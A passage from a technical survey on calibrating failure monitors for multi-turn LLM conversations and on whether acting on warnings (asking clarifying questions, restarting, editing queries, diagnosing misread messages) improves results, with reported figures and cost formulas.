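(false alarms + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 99 successful conversations and a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, the threshold may flag at most 9 of those conversations. The false-alarm rate on new conversations will then average at most 10% over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, though it can be higher for any one set.

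Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, offer a stronger guarantee, under which the rate stays below a limit α for all but a share δ of calibration sets. This requires enough successful runs that

(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ

A 5% limit with 95% certainty requires at least 59 runs, and with only 59, the threshold has to be the highest score among them.

They also replace the current score with a measure of the evidence so far:

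M = P(scores so far, if the run will fail) / P(scores so far, if the run will succeed)

If these probabilities were known exactly, an alarm at M = 20 would keep false alarms to 5% (1/20) however long the run lasted. In practice they must be estimated, so the guarantee can fail. Schirmer and colleagues found that a version relying on the guarantee exceeded limits of 5% and 10% with one model. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore set the threshold for M from the highest values in successful runs.

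In their test on HotpotQA, with a generous limit of 40%, using the raw scores as probabilities caught 84% of failed runs but flagged 60% of successful ones. Setting a threshold from the highest raw scores caught 36% of failed runs and flagged 12% of successful ones. Using M caught 78% of failed runs and flagged 31% of successful ones.

Even a well-calibrated predictor needs such a threshold. Suppose a predictor gives every run of a hard task a 10% chance of success, and 10% of the runs succeed. The predictor is perfectly calibrated, but an alarm set to go off below 20% would flag every successful run.

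Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) address a related problem in *Adaptive Stopping for Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning*. Their system searches for information until it has enough, then returns a set of possible answers that should include the right one. A separate guarantee at each turn doesn't cover a system that chooses when to stop, so they divide a total error allowance among the turns. They tested this on question answering with search, not on conversations with users.

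All these guarantees assume that the calibration data resemble the conversations in which the monitor will run. Calibrating on single prompts can break this assumption, as can a new model version, longer conversations or a different group of users. The guarantees also hold only on average over successful conversations. If five sixths of these are short with a 2% false-alarm rate, and the rest are long with a 20% rate, the overall rate is 5%.

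A limit on false alarms also does not ensure that the monitor catches failures. If state errors have the same range of scores as successes, a threshold that flags 5% of successes will flag about 5% of state errors. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, the monitors that Schirmer and colleagues tested kept false alarms within the limit but caught fewer than 80% of the successful attempts. On mathematics, at a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the monitors caught over 90% of wrong solutions when they used scores from a separate checking model, but only about half when they used the solving model's token probabilities.

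### Minimum results to report

| Result | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Failure rates with the consolidated prompt and in conversation | How many failures are state errors |
| Separate AUROCs for state errors and other failures, against the same successes | Whether the predictor detects errors caused by the conversation |
| AUROC within each turn, with the numbers of failures and successes | Whether it does more than track the turn number |
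| The same AUROCs for the turn number, history length and user's words, alone and combined with the predictor | What the predictor adds to simpler information |
| Predicted risk minus actual failure rate at each turn, and the Brier score | Whether the probabilities are right throughout the conversation |
| Accuracy of the answers given and share of questions answered, at a threshold chosen on training data | What abstaining would achieve |
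| Share of conversations without a failure that set off any alert, by length | How often the monitor would interrupt for no reason |
| Share of all failures with at least one, two and three turns of warning | Whether there is time to act |
| Number of conversations still running at each turn, and why the others ended | Whether censoring or selection could explain a trend |
| 95% intervals from resampling whole conversations or tasks, with the predictor fitted again each time | Whether the differences could be due to chance |

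## What is gained by acting on a warning

A system can predict failures well and still do worse when it acts on the predictions. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small critic to predict, partway through a run, whether a tool-using model would fail. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94, measured on only 21 held-out tasks. Whenever the predicted chance of failure was above 60%, the system either undid the model's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the model's context. On HotpotQA, this cut MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64.0% to between 34.7% and 38.5%. GLM-4.7's rate fell by at most about four percentage points, and Qwen3-8B's fell by two to seven.

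Two rates explain the losses. The recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful runs that it spoils. If a share p of runs fail without help,

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

which is positive only when p is above d / (r + d). Lee's threshold for challenges from users has the same form. In a pilot on ALFWorld's household tasks, Qwen3-8B had an r of about 12% and a d of about 56%, so interventions would help only if more than 82% of runs failed. About 89% did, and in the full test the best method with a statistically clear effect gained 2.8 points.

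Even a critic that intervened only in runs that were going to fail would have gained only four to eight points on HotpotQA. For Qwen3-8B, the success rate was 57.0% with no intervention, 51.0% with the critic's interventions, and 49.0% with random interventions at the same rate. Nearly all the damage came from interventions in the first two steps, when the model often already had the right answer and then abandoned it.

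### Asking the user a question

Kamiński and colleagues tested a gentler intervention, having the model ask a clarifying question. They used probes trained on turn-states to decide when it should ask, since with probes trained on single prompts it would stop asking too soon. When the estimated probability that information is missing is 50% or more, a fixed prompt makes the model ask about the most important missing piece, and the simulated user answers.

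Depending on the model, 74% to 88% of the turns on which the gate fired were underspecified, compared with 54% to 58% when it fired at random. The gate fired on 68% to 90% of all underspecified turns.

Three reference gates with the same prompt help separate detection errors from the effects of asking. The true-label gate fires exactly when required information is missing. The random gate fires as often as the probe gate in each conversation, but at random turns. The position gate fires until the user has revealed every scripted piece of information, including redundant ones, so it requires access to the script. The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result.

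| Method | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| All user messages restated before the final answer | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| True-label gate | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Random gate | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Position gate | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |

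The probe gate clearly beat plain generation for Granite and Gemma, did clearly worse for Qwen, and made no clear difference for Ministral. Restating the user's messages scored higher in all four models, and clearly so for Qwen and Granite.

The probe gate beat random timing by 14 to 28 points, so timing matters. Perfect detection would have added at most eight more points, the largest gap between the probe gate and the gate that used the true labels.

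Acting on a warning gained little because premature answers did little harm. In the muffin conversation, the probe estimated a 99.5% chance of missing information on the first turn and 79% on the second, and the model asked a question each time. On the third turn the estimate was only 35%, so the gate did not intervene and the model gave its premature answer of $144. It corrected itself as soon as the user mentioned the donation. In every model, conversations with and without a premature answer ended correctly at rates within four percentage points of each other. This comparison could understate the harm if models answer early mainly on easier tasks, but the small advantage of the true-label gate supports the same conclusion.

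The position gate did best, which Kamiński and colleagues take as a sign that persistent asking can help. The true-label gate may also have done worse because the model answers once the task is complete and then receives further messages, which could lead it to change a correct answer. The questions were also often poor. In 62% to 77% of conversations with the probe gate, the model asked at least one question that the remaining pieces could not answer.

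### Restarting when uncertainty jumps

Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, use a warning to restart the conversation. They average the entropy over the tokens of each reply and compare it with the previous reply:

ΔH(t) = H(t) − H(t − 1)

If the rise exceeds a threshold τ, the model rewrites all the user's messages so far as one prompt. A fresh copy of the model answers that prompt without seeing the earlier replies, and the conversation continues from there.

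Each model has its own threshold, from 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.3 for GPT-4o. The researchers set it by measuring the rises on about 80 examples from school mathematics conversations and choosing a percentile close to the model's single-prompt score on such problems. A model that solves 90% of them restarts only after the largest 10% or so of rises. This is a rule of thumb, because the share of problems a model can solve may differ from the share of turns on which it is on track.

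The table gives average scores on five of the sharded tasks.

| Model | Single prompt | Sharded conversation | User's pieces repeated at every turn | User's pieces repeated at the end | ERGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.8 | 44.3 | 54.0 | 57.7 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.4 | 57.4 | 66.3 | 75.6 |

There were too few restarts to account for these gains. GPT-4o restarted about once every 51 turns, and a question took about six turns, so at most about 12% of its conversations included a restart. If every restart had turned a complete failure into a success, the average score would have risen by about 12 points, but it rose by 24. By the same calculation, GPT-4o-mini could have gained about 21 points, but it gained more than 27.

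Something other than the restarts must account for part of the improvement. The most likely explanation is that Khalid and colleagues copied the baseline scores from Laban and Hayashi instead of rerunning the sharded conversations. Any difference in the sampled questions, the simulated user or the marking would then look like a benefit of ERGO.

The researchers tested randomly timed restarts only with Llama 3.1 8B, on 50 questions from each of three tasks. On calls to software tools, ERGO gained 12.5 points with 41 restarts, while random restarts gained 4.5 points and restarts every five turns gained 8.5, both with more restarts. This suggests that ERGO's timing helped, though differences this small could be chance. On database queries, ERGO gained 40.0 points and the fixed schedule 26.1, but ERGO restarted 96 times and the fixed schedule only 44. The researchers did not require the random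 restarts to match ERGO's rate, so the test can't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of the number of restarts.

Other evidence suggests that much of the benefit comes from the restart itself. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a second model writes a specification from the user's messages, checks the earlier replies against it and rebuilds the conversation if it finds a fault. On the sharded tasks, the second model found a fault on 94% to 99% of the turns it checked, so the warning did little to select which turns led to a rebuild. Yet accuracy on programming conversations chosen for their difficulty rose from 15.8% to 64.4%.

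Removing the old text also works better than telling the model to ignore it. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested seven models on two question sets, with users pushing a wrong answer. Retractions, instructions to ignore the pressure and self-checks each restored normal behavior in only two or three of the 14 combinations of model and question set. Deleting the pressure restored it in all 14, which is unsurprising because deletion more or less recreates the original prompt. A neutral summary, which is closer to ERGO's rewritten prompt, worked in 11.

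A restart can do serious damage when the model's replies contain information it still needs. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports that removing the model's side of the conversation reduced success to zero for every model on customer-service tasks, where the results of tool calls appear only on that side. The more careful rebuilding method avoided this but scored 7 to 12 points below leaving the conversation alone, though the difference could be due to chance.

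### Editing the query or the wording

Dokme and Heck's controller edits the model's draft database query without changing the conversation. It proposes adding a missing slot if the slot probe gives that slot a probability above 0.70, and removing a slot if the probability is below 0.50. Since the probe can't reliably identify the current value, fixed rules take the value from the user's latest explicit statement. The rules also block the removal of any requirement that the user's messages still support. They replace an existing value only if a newer message gives a different one and includes a phrase that signals a change. If the edited query is invalid, the system runs the original.

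The controller raised the share of exactly correct queries from 31.8% to 62.1% across five models, with 1,000 simulated user goals each. Task success rose less, from 27.2% to 37.1%, but even queries built from the true requirements raised it only to 42.3%. The controller therefore achieved about two thirds of the improvement that correct queries could bring.

The controller left 96.5% of correct draft queries correct and repaired 40.1% of wrong ones. A separately trained tracker, which rebuilt the full list of requirements at every search, had almost the same repair rate and task success but preserved only 65.4% of correct drafts. By the formula of Vasudev and colleagues, the controller improves the queries overall if more than about 8% of the drafts are wrong, and the tracker only if more than about 46% are.

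Dokme and Heck also tested whether the probe was responsible for the gain. The controller produced exactly correct queries on 70.8% of recorded turns from Qwen-7B and 64.0% of those from Llama-8B. The best results without a working probe were 58.6% and 50.9%, in comparisons that included making random edits at the same rate and shuffling the probe's outputs. So the fixed rules account for some of the gain, but the probe adds to it.

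The controller restored 83.3% of deployment omissions, where the model seemed to have the requirement and its value but left them out, but only 13.1% of binding omissions, where the model favored a wrong value. Adding a forgotten parking requirement is fairly easy once the probe flags it, but choosing between "north" and "centre" depends on whether the rules can parse the user's wording. The method also needs a fixed list of slots and a vocabulary taken from the database, so it would not apply directly to something like the snowball problem.

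ConfChat intervenes even earlier, while the model is choosing its words. Zhang and colleagues take the likeliest next tokens and mix the model's probability for each one with the confidence that MTCal, their trained calibrator, assigns to it:

score = λ × probability + (1 − λ) × confidence

After the first turn, ConfChat adds the scores of candidates from the first answer to those of the current one, which favors tokens that both answers support. It improved accuracy on first answers by 1.30% on average and kept accuracy fairly stable when users tried to persuade the model. This stability may come partly from the influence of the first answer rather than from the confidence scores. That influence could be harmful if the user had changed a requirement. Scoring several candidates for every token is also slow.

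### Finding the message that the model misread

Sometimes the first clear warning is that the user rejects the result. A full restart would then throw away everything the system got right. Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026), in *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, instead estimate which earlier message the system misread. Their method, Loci, needs a list of everything the user might want and a record of the constraints the system has applied. Each remaining candidate gets a weight:

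weight = prior × the product, over the constraints, of ρ if the candidate fits and (1 − ρ) × κ if it does not

Here ρ is the assumed chance that the system read a message correctly, and κ reflects how likely a particular misreading is. Dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. The suspicion on a constraint is the total probability of the candidates it rules out.

Suppose a user asks for a cheap hotel in the centre with parking, but the system records "cheap", "north" and "parking". The user rejects the hotel it proposes, and four others remain. Two are cheap and central with parking, one is expensive and in the north with parking, and one is cheap and central without parking. With equal priors, ρ at 0.9 and κ at 1, each of the first three hotels violates one recorded constraint and has a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.081. The last violates two and has a weight of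 0.009. The suspicion is 68% on "north", 32% on "cheap" and 4% on "parking". These add up to more than 100% because more than one constraint can be wrong at once.

If the highest suspicion for any constraint is low, the system continues. If it is moderate, the system asks the user to confirm that constraint, and if it is high, the system deletes the constraint without asking. The researchers chose the two cut-offs using other examples.

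Loci was tested on guessing games in which Llama 3.1 8B wrote the questions and interpreted the answers. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 more interactions to recover across four subjects, compared with 20.2 for checking the most recent constraints first and 41.8 for starting again. In each subject, Loci needed 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative. When Llama ranked the likely mistakes, recovery took longer than with Loci, perhaps because whatever caused Llama to misread an answer also affected its diagnosis.

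The three-way rule had a smaller advantage on hotel and restaurant requests from MultiWOZ with artificial errors, where it took 2.6 interactions compared with 3.2 for a restart. The system could recover a lost requirement in these requests with one direct question. Deleting suspicious constraints without checking them did even better than the three-way rule.

Loci assumes that the user's goal never changes, so it doesn't fit the original hotel conversation, where the user switched areas. The tests also assumed that users always answer confirmation questions correctly. The method can't start until a failure is visible.

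### When to ask, restart or do nothing

The idea of choosing between acting and asking by expected utility goes back at least to work by Paek and Horvitz in 2000, which *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes. A question is worth asking only if the expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user, a principle that *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) also adopts. Adding the cost of the interruption to the earlier formula gives

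net gain per warning = q × r − (1 − q) × d − k

where q is the warning's precision, meaning the share of warnings after which the result would be wrong if the system did nothing. The recovery and disruption rates now apply only to cases with a warning. The cost k is on a scale where a correct result is worth 1, and leaving the answer alone has a net gain of zero.

Suppose asking the user a question turns 50% of failures into successes and 2% of successes into failures, and carries a penalty of 0.10. Suppose also that restarting from a rewritten prompt turns 70% of failures into successes and 30% of successes into failures, but carries a penalty of only 0.02 because the user doesn't have to do anything.

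| Precision | Net gain from asking | Net gain from restarting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.02 | −0.12 | Leave the answer alone |
| 30% | +0.04 | −0.02 | Ask |
| 60% | +0.19 | +0.28 | Restart |

With these numbers, asking becomes worthwhile at a precision of 23%, and restarting becomes the better choice at 42%. If the user is busy and the penalty for a question is 0.30, asking is never the best choice. If a restart would lose tool results and spoil 80% of successes, asking is best up to a precision of 71%.

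Precision in this formula means the share of warnings that occur in conversations that would have failed. Kamiński and colleagues report a precision of 74% to 88%, but they count a warning as correct if the turn had missing information, whether or not the conversation would have failed. With plain generation, 98% of Qwen's conversations contained a premature answer, but only about 24% ended with a wrong result. If the warnings had a precision of 24% for final failures, asking would barely break even in this example.

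Kamiński and colleagues also tried a threshold based on costs:

τ = (κ + λ − 1 + a) / (a + λ)

Here κ is the penalty for an extra exchange (0.1), λ is the added penalty for asking when the user has already said enough (0.7), and a is the model's accuracy on answerable tasks. This formula follows if a premature answer is worth nothing and a question always leads to success. Neither was true in the conversations tested, and the new threshold lowered Gemma's success rate from 58.4% to 40.7% without clearly helping the other models.

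It is safer to measure the rates directly by running the same tasks with and without the intervention. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks. If only about a tenth of those succeed without help, as in ALFWorld, the estimate of how often the intervention turns a success into a failure will be based on only about 5 to 10 tasks.
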